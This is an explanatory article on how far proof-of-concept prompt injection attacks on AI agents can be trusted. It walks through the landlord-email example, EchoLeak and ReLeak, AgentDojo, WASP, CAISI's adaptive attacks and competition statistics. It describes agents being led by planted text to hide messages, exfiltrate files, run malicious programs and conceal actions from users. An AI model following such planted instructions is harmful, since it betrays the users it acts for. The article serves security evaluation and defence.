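# How reliable and generalisable are proof-of-concept prompt injection attacks on AI agents?

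## What a prompt injection demonstration is and what it can claim

A prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the model's input. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides it in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a file in a code repository. Security researchers have published demonstrations since 2022, and many recent ones concern AI products that can take actions as well as generate text. A typical demonstration shows one attack succeeding against one product. Readers often draw broader conclusions from it, and these are sometimes justified.

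### How an agent comes to follow a stranger's instructions

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it can use tools, for example to send messages, browse the web or run code. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what input the model receives, which tools it has and what happens to its output.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe an agent's usual cycle. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch background documents and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the accumulated text from which the model produces its next step, and the cycle starts again.

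Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the morning's unread mail. The harness offers tools for listing messages, opening them and changing their read status. One message, from a stranger, contains a line telling the agent to mark a notice from the user's landlord about a deadline as read. When the model opens the stranger's message, that line enters its context. If the model then writes a tool call that changes the notice's status, the harness carries it out, and the notice drops off the list of unread mail. The attacker did this by sending an email, without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

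This can happen because the model receives everything as one stream of text. Wang and colleagues class the developer's and user's words as trusted and tool results as untrusted, but all of them sit in the same context, separated only by textual markers. Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database treat anything entered in the form as data, even if it looks like a command.

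A language model has no such switch, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can label the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less authority, which makes a hijacking less likely but still possible. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into using its privileges for them, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw.

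If he is right, it should surprise nobody that some injection works against some agent. The useful information in a demonstration is what the attacker needed, how many tries the attack took, and what the agent was able to do.

### From a translation trick to product disclosures

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, instead followed an instruction inside it. The next day, the programmer Willison (2022) described the examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, giving the attack the name still used for it. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but did not know how to prevent prompt injection reliably.

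In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that when an application retrieves outside material, anyone who can write that material can prompt the model without access to the user's session. They built mock applications on OpenAI models with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. In one demonstration, a planted email got the mock mail client to send the injection to the user's contacts. The team prepared the content that the tools returned and set the models' sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output.

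They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. To avoid planting anything on the public web, they put the instructions in hidden comments in local web pages and opened those pages beside the chat. Injection was also possible in GitHub Copilot's code completion, but it was "very sensitive to context" and lost much of its effect inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues reported that their injections were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt. This gives some indication of the effort an attacker needs, but it is only an impression, because they did not measure success rates or count failures. They left to later work how often users' requests trigger an injection and how well it holds up over a conversation. They also warned that nobody could guarantee exact reproduction on a closed product whose settings they did not control.

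Product disclosures have since become routine. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. "Zero-click" means the victim need not open or click anything. The security firm Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

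That August the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and Google Jules among the targets, and says many vendors had not fixed the problem 90 or 120 days after being notified. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. The newest case is ReLeak, a set of three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The EchoLeak team, now at Cato Networks, disclosed them on 3 December 2026.

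### One claim that a demonstration proves and four that it may suggest

A proof of concept shows that an attack worked at least once under stated conditions. It makes an existence claim, which is that for at least one combination of planted message, user request, model, harness, settings and date, the assistant marked the landlord's notice as read. One sound example proves the claim, and failures under other conditions don't disprove it. One example also refutes a vendor's claim that a filter stops every injection. ReLeak is evidence of this kind. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against injection failed to block any of the three attacks.

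Even the existence claim takes some care to establish. Some mail programs mark a message as read as soon as anything opens it, so an assistant that summarises unread mail might mark the notice as read without any attack. The demonstrator therefore needs a comparison run, with the same request and mailbox but without the planted line, in which the notice stays unread. The evidence should be the state of the mailbox, because a model's reply can describe an action that never happened. The planted line must also arrive by email from outside, as a real attacker could send it. This condition is part of the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and can repeat.

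A reader may also infer that the attack works *often*. This is a claim about repeatability, which is how often the same attack succeeds when run again on the same system in the same configuration. Model output usually involves some randomness, so the same mailbox and request can lead to different actions on different runs. To support the claim, a researcher has to send the same message many times, resetting the mailbox each time, and report every failure as well as every success. A single success shows little more than that the success rate is above zero. It also helps to know how many wordings the researcher tried and discarded, because the message that did best out of fifty in a first trial will tend to do worse in a second.

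An attack transfers if it succeeds on a system other than the one it was developed on. Testing that here would mean sending the same message to assistants built on other models, and to the same model inside other mail products with different tools and confirmation steps. The researcher's choice of targets also matters. A list of only the products where the attack succeeded shows that the weakness is not limited to one of them, but not how many products resisted it. Ravia wrote that the technique behind EchoLeak "may have other manifestations" in other chatbots and agents, and a demonstration on one product can support little more than that possibility.

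To claim that an attack will *keep* working, researchers need to test it on later dates, because a vendor can change the model, the system prompt or a filter at any time. They also need to decide what counts as the same attack. An attacker replays a fixed attack word for word but revises an adaptive one in response to the target's behaviour. The landlord message might stop working in March while a reworded version gets through in April. For example, Microsoft patched the three ReLeak flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to Faisal, so the published attacks no longer worked on the day of disclosure. But the same team had already broken the same assistant in 2025, and broke it again after Microsoft repaired it.

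Serious *harm* is a separate matter from all of these. The impact of an attack is the harm it causes in a particular deployment, which can range from none to a great deal even when the attack only marks one email as read. If the notice gives the tenant until Friday to object to something and the tenant finds it on Monday, the attack has done damage, though there may be none if the landlord also sent a letter. Showing serious harm requires establishing what the assistant's tools can reach, whether the harness asks the user to confirm, who would notice and could undo the change, and what the attacker gains. It also requires demonstrating the harmful action itself, since an agent that can be led to mark an email as read may still refuse to forward a password.

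One of these claims can be true without the others. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries could matter a lot to someone who can send ten thousand emails for free, while one that works every time but only clears a flag may matter to hardly anybody. News coverage tends to treat the claims as one. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented ReLeak under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". In security, a campaign is a sustained operation by real attackers, but Cato had reported its findings privately to Microsoft and knew of no use of them against anyone.

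### The kinds of evidence

The claim that an attack is possible usually rests on a *single disclosure*. A researcher attacks a real, named product, reports the flaw to the vendor and publishes the attack, often after the vendor has fixed it. A patch is fair evidence that the flaw was real. But researchers publish the attacks that worked and seldom report how often those attacks failed.

In a *public competition*, many people try to hijack the same set of agents for a reward. They come up with far more ideas than one team would, so the results are good evidence of what determined attackers can find. The results are less informative about how often any one message succeeds, because entrants can usually keep trying until something works.

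*Live replication* means running an attack on the real software in an isolated account. For the email assistant, that would be a test mailbox on the actual service, with no real person's mail in it. The vendor's filters and hidden instructions remain active, which is the main advantage over a simulation. The drawback is that the vendor may change the product between runs.

*Field observation* looks at what real attackers do. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. Such emails show that attackers have tried prompt injection, but not whether any assistant followed the hidden instructions.

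The remaining kind is the *simulated benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and attacks run in imitation software. Most published numbers come from these benchmarks.

### AgentDojo

The standard simulated benchmark is *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It has four simulated environments with invented data. Each has a set of user tasks, which are the legitimate jobs, and a smaller set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The security tests pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

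| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The email example would fit easily into Workspace. The summary is the user task, marking the notice as read is the injection task, and the body of the stranger's email is the placeholder where the attack text goes. After the run, a short program checks the mailbox to see whether the notice's status changed. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred a program to a second language model as the judge of whether an attack succeeded, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model used as the judge. Other checks record whether the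 agent finished the user's task, with and without an attack, because a useless agent that refuses to do anything would also be safe from hijacking.

AgentDojo records which tool calls each user task requires, so that the attack text can be planted where the agent will look. Its scores therefore describe what happens once the agent has read the attack. They don't measure how often an attacker could get the text in front of an agent.

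The name AgentDojo also covers more than one set of tests. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it to be extended, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes over 900 task combinations. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that CAISI fixed bugs and added more serious attack goals, including running an untrusted program and exfiltrating all of a user's files. *SecPO* (October 2026), a defence paper, runs its fixed attacks on all four environments but its adaptive attacks on only 80 task pairs, none from Banking. Two AgentDojo scores may not be comparable unless both papers state the version and subset they used.

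Other researchers have found weaknesses in the simulation itself. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some attacks overwrite information the user's task depends on, such as the details of a bill the agent is supposed to pay, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot complete the task. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that each test ends with the session, which leaves out attacks that are stored in an agent's memory and take effect days later.

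Wang and colleagues criticise benchmarks of this type more generally because the user's request spells out nearly everything the agent has to do, so a defence can score well by ignoring whatever the agent reads along the way. A real assistant often has to act on what it reads, for example when its user asks it to deal with whatever the landlord wants. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark modelled on AgentDojo, partly addresses this with longer tasks that run across several applications and require the agent to change its plan partway through.

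## What counts as a successful attack

A program can tell whether the attack on the email agent worked by checking if the landlord's notice is still unread. Some researchers instead count an attack as successful once the agent starts to follow the planted text, while others also require that the user doesn't notice. They all call the result an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Both numbers depend on definitions, and changing a definition can turn a rate of 86% into one of 17%.

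### From reading the text to fooling the user

The attack on the email agent has to get through five stages. The agent reads the stranger's message. It follows the planted instruction instead of ignoring it or warning the tenant. It makes the right tool call, naming the landlord's notice rather than another message. The call takes effect, so the notice drops off the list of unread mail and stays off. Finally, the tenant doesn't notice in time to act. Since the attack can fail at any stage, a success rate measured at an early stage will usually be higher than one measured at a later stage.

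Even the first stage can fail unnoticed. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt injection benchmark whose software planted the attack text only if a field describing its location matched one of four fixed phrases. For 39 of the 43 attacks the field didn't match, so the software left the text out but still ran the test and counted it as an attack.

The same benchmark also had a fault at the third stage. It recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. Many of the legitimate tasks needed that tool too, so an agent that ignored the attack and did its job could be counted as hijacked. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs and found a success rate of 21.7% when the scoring program checked only the tool's name, but 1.2% when it also checked the arguments (the values the agent passed to the tool). One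 small open model had a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. On the repaired benchmark its rate was zero, although it had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks.

What the attacker asks for also affects how far an attack gets. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,560 tests on an open-source agent framework. Rule-based scoring classed 68.4% of runs as explicit refusals, 2.0% as partial successes and 5.6% as full successes. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model but achieved none of the attacker's goal. The tools that could do damage were dummies that logged each call without carrying it out, so a full success meant that the agent had attempted the action the attacker wanted.

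Three of the 35 attacker goals required only a particular phrase in the agent's answer, not an action. A language model judge rated 35.7% of runs with those goals as full successes, compared with 2.5% of runs with the other 32, so the three goals accounted for more than half of all full successes. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar gap for Claude Sonnet 5. Attackers who could revise their text achieved 40.57% of goals that needed only a changed answer, but 7.90% of those that needed a change in an application. Printing an attacker's phrase is good evidence that an agent read and followed the attacker's text, but much weaker evidence that it would have sent the attacker a file.

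At the fourth stage, the effect has to last. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on nine imitation websites with three automated checks. The first two establish that the harmful change was absent before the run and present when the agent stopped, and the third catches changes that the agent made and then undid. Whether an undone change should count depends on the change. An agent can't take back an email, but one that switches a privacy setting off and on again may have done no damage.

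Some attacks have two steps separated by a delay, and the success rate of the second step is easy to mistake for that of the whole attack. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) studied attacks on the agent OpenClaw that first plant something in its saved files and later lead it to do harm. For several of these, the researchers themselves put the poisoned text into the files, so the first step succeeded every time. The rates they report for the second step therefore apply only when the first has worked. If an agent accepted the poisoned text half the time and acted on it in 80% of those cases, the whole attack would succeed 40% of the time.

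Most tests leave out the fifth stage. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, included it in the rules of a public competition. In one scenario, which closely resembles the landlord example, a planted marketing email has to get an assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks the tool call, and a language model scores the assistant's reply for concealment. In most scenarios the attack must pass both checks. If the assistant marks the message as read but tells the user about it, the attack would succeed under AgentDojo's kind of check but fail in the competition.

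Whether the user notices an attack depends partly on whether the agent still completes the original task. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a report to the user's supervisor, as asked, and also to the attacker. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents and found that attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half of runs while leaving the shopping task largely intact. The paper calls this "stealthy parasitism", and checking only that the shopping was done would miss it. AgentDojo has scored some such cases badly. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that one AgentDojo task counts as complete only if the recipient's inbox holds exactly one new message. If an attack causes a second message, the benchmark records the user's task as failed, even though the agent did what the user wanted.

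An agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that much earlier work judged attacks by the text the model produced, which misses network requests and file operations that don't appear in the reply.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured an early and a late stage of each attack on the same runs. The benchmark tests web agents on working copies of the software-development site GitLab and a Reddit-style forum. The attacker is an ordinary member of the site who can post and comment but can't alter the page or anyone else's posts. There are 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on an account. Combining each goal with two user tasks and two ways of writing the planted text gives 84 cases.

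For each run, GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checked the website to see whether the attacker had achieved their goal. All the agents below had some defence, either a warning in the system prompt or training to give web content less authority.

| Model | Diverted from the user's task | Attacker's goal achieved |
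|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 of 84 (85.7%) | 14 of 84 (16.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 of 84 (51.2%) | 2 of 84 (2.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 of 84 (50.0%) | 3 of 84 (3.6%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 2 of 84 (2.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 19 of 84 (22.6%) | 1 of 84 (1.2%) |

Either 86% or 17% would be a fair headline figure for o1. For each of the other four models, the rate in the last column is based on only one to three successful attacks, so their ranking by that rate means very little.

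Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one set-up to find out what happened in between. In nearly half of the cases, its first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, and often it clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. They called this "security through incompetence". Debenedetti and colleagues had seen the same thing a year earlier in AgentDojo, where weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

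An attack's success rate can be low because the agent resists, rarely starting on the attacker's task, or because it often starts but seldom finishes. In the second case, the low rate may not last, because a more capable model with the same weakness will probably finish more often, as o1 did. The models in WASP are now old, but the two stages are still worth measuring separately. Huang and colleagues record both how often an agent clicks on a planted link or button and how often the attack achieves its goal. The second figure alone would not show how often agents clicked.

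### What a success rate estimates

A success rate describes only the runs it was measured on, but people use it to draw conclusions about other runs, as doctors use the survival rate in a clinical trial to predict how future patients will do. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. Their threat model has to specify what counts as success, what range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's information and resources.

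Two attack success rates are worth comparing only if they measure comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would be a mistake, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix it. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that similarly mismatched comparisons are common in AI security.

In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. One published study reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an older one. But the new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising, while the older method generated only one. If each response has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* responses succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at just 1% and 392 responses, that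 chance is 98%. The comparison therefore can't show that the new method is better, because much of its lead may come from the extra tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreaking method, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. With increased sampling randomness, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaking methods had reported an 88% success rate for its best method on that model, though with a different judge.

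This point about the number of tries largely applies to prompt injection too, where no single measure of success suits every attacker. For a stranger who can send one email to one tenant, the relevant measure is the single-try success rate. For someone who can write to the same tenant every day, it is the chance that at least one message works, and for a fraudster writing to ten thousand tenants, it is the number who will be affected. The formula assumes that each try is independent, which is false if, for example, a filter blocks the same message every time.

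Their second point concerns the judge. Suppose a judge correctly recognises some fraction of real successes (its hit rate) and wrongly flags some fraction of failures (its false-alarm rate). The success rate it reports will on average be:

hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge nevertheless reports a success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. To produce these figures, it must catch 90% of successful attacks on the first system and count 30% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. Because the judge's mix of errors differs between the systems, the second looks safer even though both are equally vulnerable.

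Prompt injection is in one respect easier to judge than jailbreaking, because a program can check whether a message was marked as read, while people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Shaw's audit shows that a program can still check the wrong fact. Judges also disagree, most of all about partial successes. On the same 14,560 runs, the rule-based judge used by Ying and colleagues found 298 partial successes and their language model judge found 1,060. The disagreement also varied with the style of attack, so a ranking of those styles partly reflects the judge's errors. For plain-text attacks that disguised their wording, the full success rate was 13.6% according to the rule-based judge and 9.1% according to the language model judge. The two judges nearly agreed on attacks that pretended the user's task was already finished.

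Threat models are harder to specify for indirect prompt injection than for jailbreaking. A jailbreaking threat model mostly needs to describe the attacker and the request. One for indirect injection must also describe where the attacker can plant text and what the user has asked the agent to do, because both affect the result.

Equal attack success rates can also mislead. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares two defended agents with attack success rates of zero. In one, a program outside the model blocked risky tools unless the platform had a record that someone had authorised them. The other relied on a strongly worded prompt, and its model still tried to call the malicious tool in 23% of cases. Most of those calls had blank arguments, and they didn't count as successful attacks because they couldn't do anything. The second agent also completed none of 20 ordinary tasks, while the first completed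 all 20.

Benchmarks use many definitions of a successful attack, which may be one reason they disagree about which models are safest. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Some disagreement is to be expected because the benchmarks cover different risks, only one of which is prompt injection. Still, the low agreement is a reason not to read any one of these benchmarks as a general ranking of safety.

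None of this undermines a demonstration meant only to show that an attack is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude testing that serves as an "existence proof", since its aim isn't to measure anything, but their conditions apply once someone reports the result as a percentage.

### When the test does the attacker's work

Part of the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench, a widely used benchmark, came from the way the test was built. The agent splits a user's request into two smaller tasks and chooses tools for each. Some of the available tools belong to the attacker, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls one of them. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Rishika Bhagwatkar, Kevin Kasa and colleagues, found that the benchmark added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection for each task even when the agent had not chosen it.

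The attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25% when the agent could pick freely from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's.

The planted text should have had to persuade the agent to select the attacker's tool, but the benchmark had already selected it, so an attack counted as a success if the agent called the tool. In the terms used by Chouldechova and colleagues, the original figure estimates how often an agent uses a hostile tool that has already been selected for it, and the corrected figure estimates how often the agent both selects and uses the tool. An attacker who can install tools on a victim's agent might reasonably care about something like the original figure. But that figure was presented as evidence about planted text, and 73.58% is far too high for that purpose.

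Even the lower figure needs some care. Several of the attacker's tools do harmless things or return harmless-looking results, but the benchmark still counts a call to one of them as a success.

### Three success rates from one competition

The choice of denominator can affect a success rate as much as the definition of success. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could see the agent's response and retry as often as they liked, and the judges assessed an attempt only when the participant submitted it. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

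| What counts as a trial | Successes | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 8,648 | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Every submission for judging | 8,648 | 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Every model in the competition | 13 | 13 | 100% |

Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives rates of 0.5% to 8.5% for single models. This is a sensible choice because it includes the failures that participants saw for themselves and didn't submit. It may slightly undercount successes, because nobody judged the unsubmitted attempts. The 12.8% rate is how often the judges accepted an attack that a participant had already watched and thought worth submitting. The last row shows that every model was successfully attacked at least once, but not how much work that took.

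All three figures are correct, so a company that wanted its product to look safe could quote 3.2%, while one selling a defence could quote 12.8% or 100%. None of them measures the chance that a particular message will work on a second try.

Success rates can also be calculated using only the attacks that reached the agent. When *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) recalculated its rates this way, those for Claude models stayed the same and those for GPT models went up. A rate based on all attacks describes the whole system, including any luck or filtering that keeps the text away from the model, while a rate based only on attacks that reached the agent describes the model once it has read the text.

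### The sixth question on the quiz

All of these definitions depend on knowing what the user authorised, which is sometimes unclear. In an experiment in November 2026, Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete worked answer sheet (*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, 2026). The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained text that software could extract but a reader couldn't see, including a sixth algebra problem.

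Both assistants solved the sixth problem, and neither added one when working from the clean version. But neither visibly answered a request in the hidden text to say which model it was, and both ignored another request involving a cryptographic signature. Both noted on their answer sheets that the extra problem was not on the printed quiz. Each assistant had only one run with each version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

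Howard regards it as a quiet form of prompt injection, because untrusted text changed what the assistants took their job to be. Somebody hid an instruction where the user couldn't see it, and the assistants carried it out. But the user had asked them to answer the questions in the attached file, which makes every question in the quiz an instruction that the user wants followed. On that reading, the assistants did as they were told. They might still have made a mistake, since a teacher who wanted an answer key for five questions got one for six, but a conscientious helper could make the same mistake when a request is vague.

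*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) draws two distinctions that help a little. The first is between attacks that pull an agent away from its task and attacks that leave the task alone but change the result. The sixth question looks more like the second kind. The paper also doesn't count misleading content as an attack if it would fool a person too. Someone reading the printed page would never have seen the sixth question, which suggests it was an attack, but someone listening to the file with a screen reader might have heard it and answered it too.

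The assistants seem best described as obeying the document. They answered the one hidden item that looked like part of the quiz and did not follow the ones that tried to direct them as AI systems. This counts as a successful injection only if the user's permission was limited to the printed questions, which is unclear from the request to answer "the attached Algebra II quiz". If the user had asked for answers to the five printed questions, a sixth answer would have been a clear violation. A program that checked for an extra answer would record two successes out of two, but neither would count under the competition's rule on concealment, because both assistants told the user what they had found.

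## Whether the same attack works twice

The email that got the assistant to hide the landlord's notice may not work a second time, even if the mailbox, the tenant's request and the software are all the same. Repeatability is therefore the probability, *p*, that the attack succeeds on any one run.

### Why runs differ, and what extra tries are worth

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one partly at random. Each chosen token affects the probabilities of later ones, so a small difference early in a run can grow. On one run the model may open the stranger's message and immediately mark the notice as read, while on another it may first write that the message looks suspicious, which makes it less likely to follow the message's instructions.

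Greshake and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token. Results can still vary, because servers that handle many requests at once introduce tiny numerical differences. An attack that works 60% of the time at a product's normal setting may work every time at 0, which makes it look more reliable than it is, or it may never work.

Attacks that need several actions in a row have more chances to fail. If the agent has to make four tool calls and has a 90% chance of making each one, the attack succeeds 66% of the time.

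An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high *p*. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5% for each email, the chance that at least one works is 51% with 14 emails and 95% with 59.

The tries may depend on one another even without a filter. For example, if the assistant warns the tenant about the first message, the tenant may block the sender. An attacker who rewords the message after each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

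Putting an average success rate into the formula can also overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. Most published rates are averages over many cases, some easy and some nearly impossible. If an attack always works in half the cases and never works in the other half, the average is 50% after one try and still 50% after ten, but the formula gives 99.9% for ten tries. Because the formula rises steeply at low values of *p* and then flattens out, applying it to an average always gives a figure at least as high as applying it to each case and averaging the results.

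### Twenty-five tries at five goals

CAISI directly tested repeated attacks in a study published in January 2025. The agents ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the specific success rates are out of date.

The model was one of the most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. But those attacks were already known, and a real attacker could look for weaknesses particular to the new model, so CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks aimed at it. They developed these on a random selection of user tasks from the Workspace environment and tested them on other Workspace tasks they had set aside, so that an attack wouldn't score well just because its wording suited the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, which suggests the original 11% was due more to the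 weakness of the existing attacks than to the model's resistance.

The new attacks, which the team wrote for Workspace, also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. CAISI took this as a sign that real attackers may succeed without knowing much about an agent's environment, but the evidence comes from one model in one set of simulations.

CAISI then looked at five attacker goals separately:

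- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals, and sending the user a ransom demand

The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely by goal. Attempts to run the malicious program often succeeded, which is serious because a program on the user's computer can enable many other attacks. Attempts to steal the files succeeded much less often, perhaps partly because they take so many steps. CAISI argues that file theft still deserves attention because it would do far more damage than a harmless email.

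The team then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have been practically 100%, because the probability of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion.

The cases must therefore have differed in difficulty. For example, four goals that each succeed 71% of the time and one that never succeeds would average 57% on a single try and 80% after 25. The real rates didn't split this neatly, and some of the variation may have come from the user tasks rather than the attacker's goals, but some cases must have failed on all or nearly all attempts. Retrying helps an attacker most with goals that succeed occasionally, and hardly at all with goals that always or never succeed.

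Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Given the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. By then the attacker had already succeeded in all the easy cases, so the remaining attempts were mostly on hard ones.

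### Lucky attacks

Some published attacks succeeded the first time by luck. Suppose a team writes 1,000 candidate messages. Unknown to the team, 900 of them work 2% of the time and 100 work 60% of the time. If the team tries each message once, about 78 will succeed, made up of 60 of the good messages and 18 of the poor ones.

The team runs those 78 messages again. About 36 of the good ones succeed a second time, and probably none of the poor ones, so the success rate is about 47%. The messages and the model are the same, and the vendor has fixed nothing. The rate fell from 100% because the team had selected the 78 for having succeeded.

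How far the success rate falls on the second run depends on how many of the candidate messages are good. If only 10 of the 1,000 were good, about 26 would succeed on the first run, and only 15% of those would succeed again on the second. Two teams could each honestly report an attack that worked, even if one attack succeeded several times as often as the other when repeated.

Correcting for this takes little extra work. The team can treat the first success as a discovery and calculate the success rate only from later runs. It can also keep only the messages that succeed again on a second run. Nearly all of these 36 or so messages are good ones, and they would succeed about 59% of the time on a third run.

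Selection also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on capabilities and safety tests published with the model in July, includes results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark that builds on the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. People attacked a set of models in 28 scenarios, and the benchmark kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several of the models. These attacks are much stronger than typical ones, which makes them useful for testing what a determined attacker could do. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models attacked to produce them, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable with the others. A model used to select the attacks will tend to look worse on the benchmark.

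### What five runs can show

Even without selection, a few runs are consistent with a wide range of true success rates. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For small samples, statisticians often use a version called the Wilson interval.

If an attack fails five times out of five, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 43%. Even an attack with a 43% success rate would fail five times in a row about 6% of the time. If the attack succeeds five times out of five, the interval runs from 57% to 100%, and if it succeeds three times, from 23% to 88%.

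Five runs are enough to tell an attack that nearly always works from one that nearly never does, which is sufficient for some purposes. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran each of its attacks five times on real software-development workflows, and on GitHub Actions all five runs of an attack always gave the same result. Five runs are much less useful for judging whether an attack meets a threshold, such as OpenAI's rule that a reported injection must work at least half the time. If an attack succeeds in four runs out of five, the confidence interval for its success rate starts at 38%, so the true rate could still be below half.

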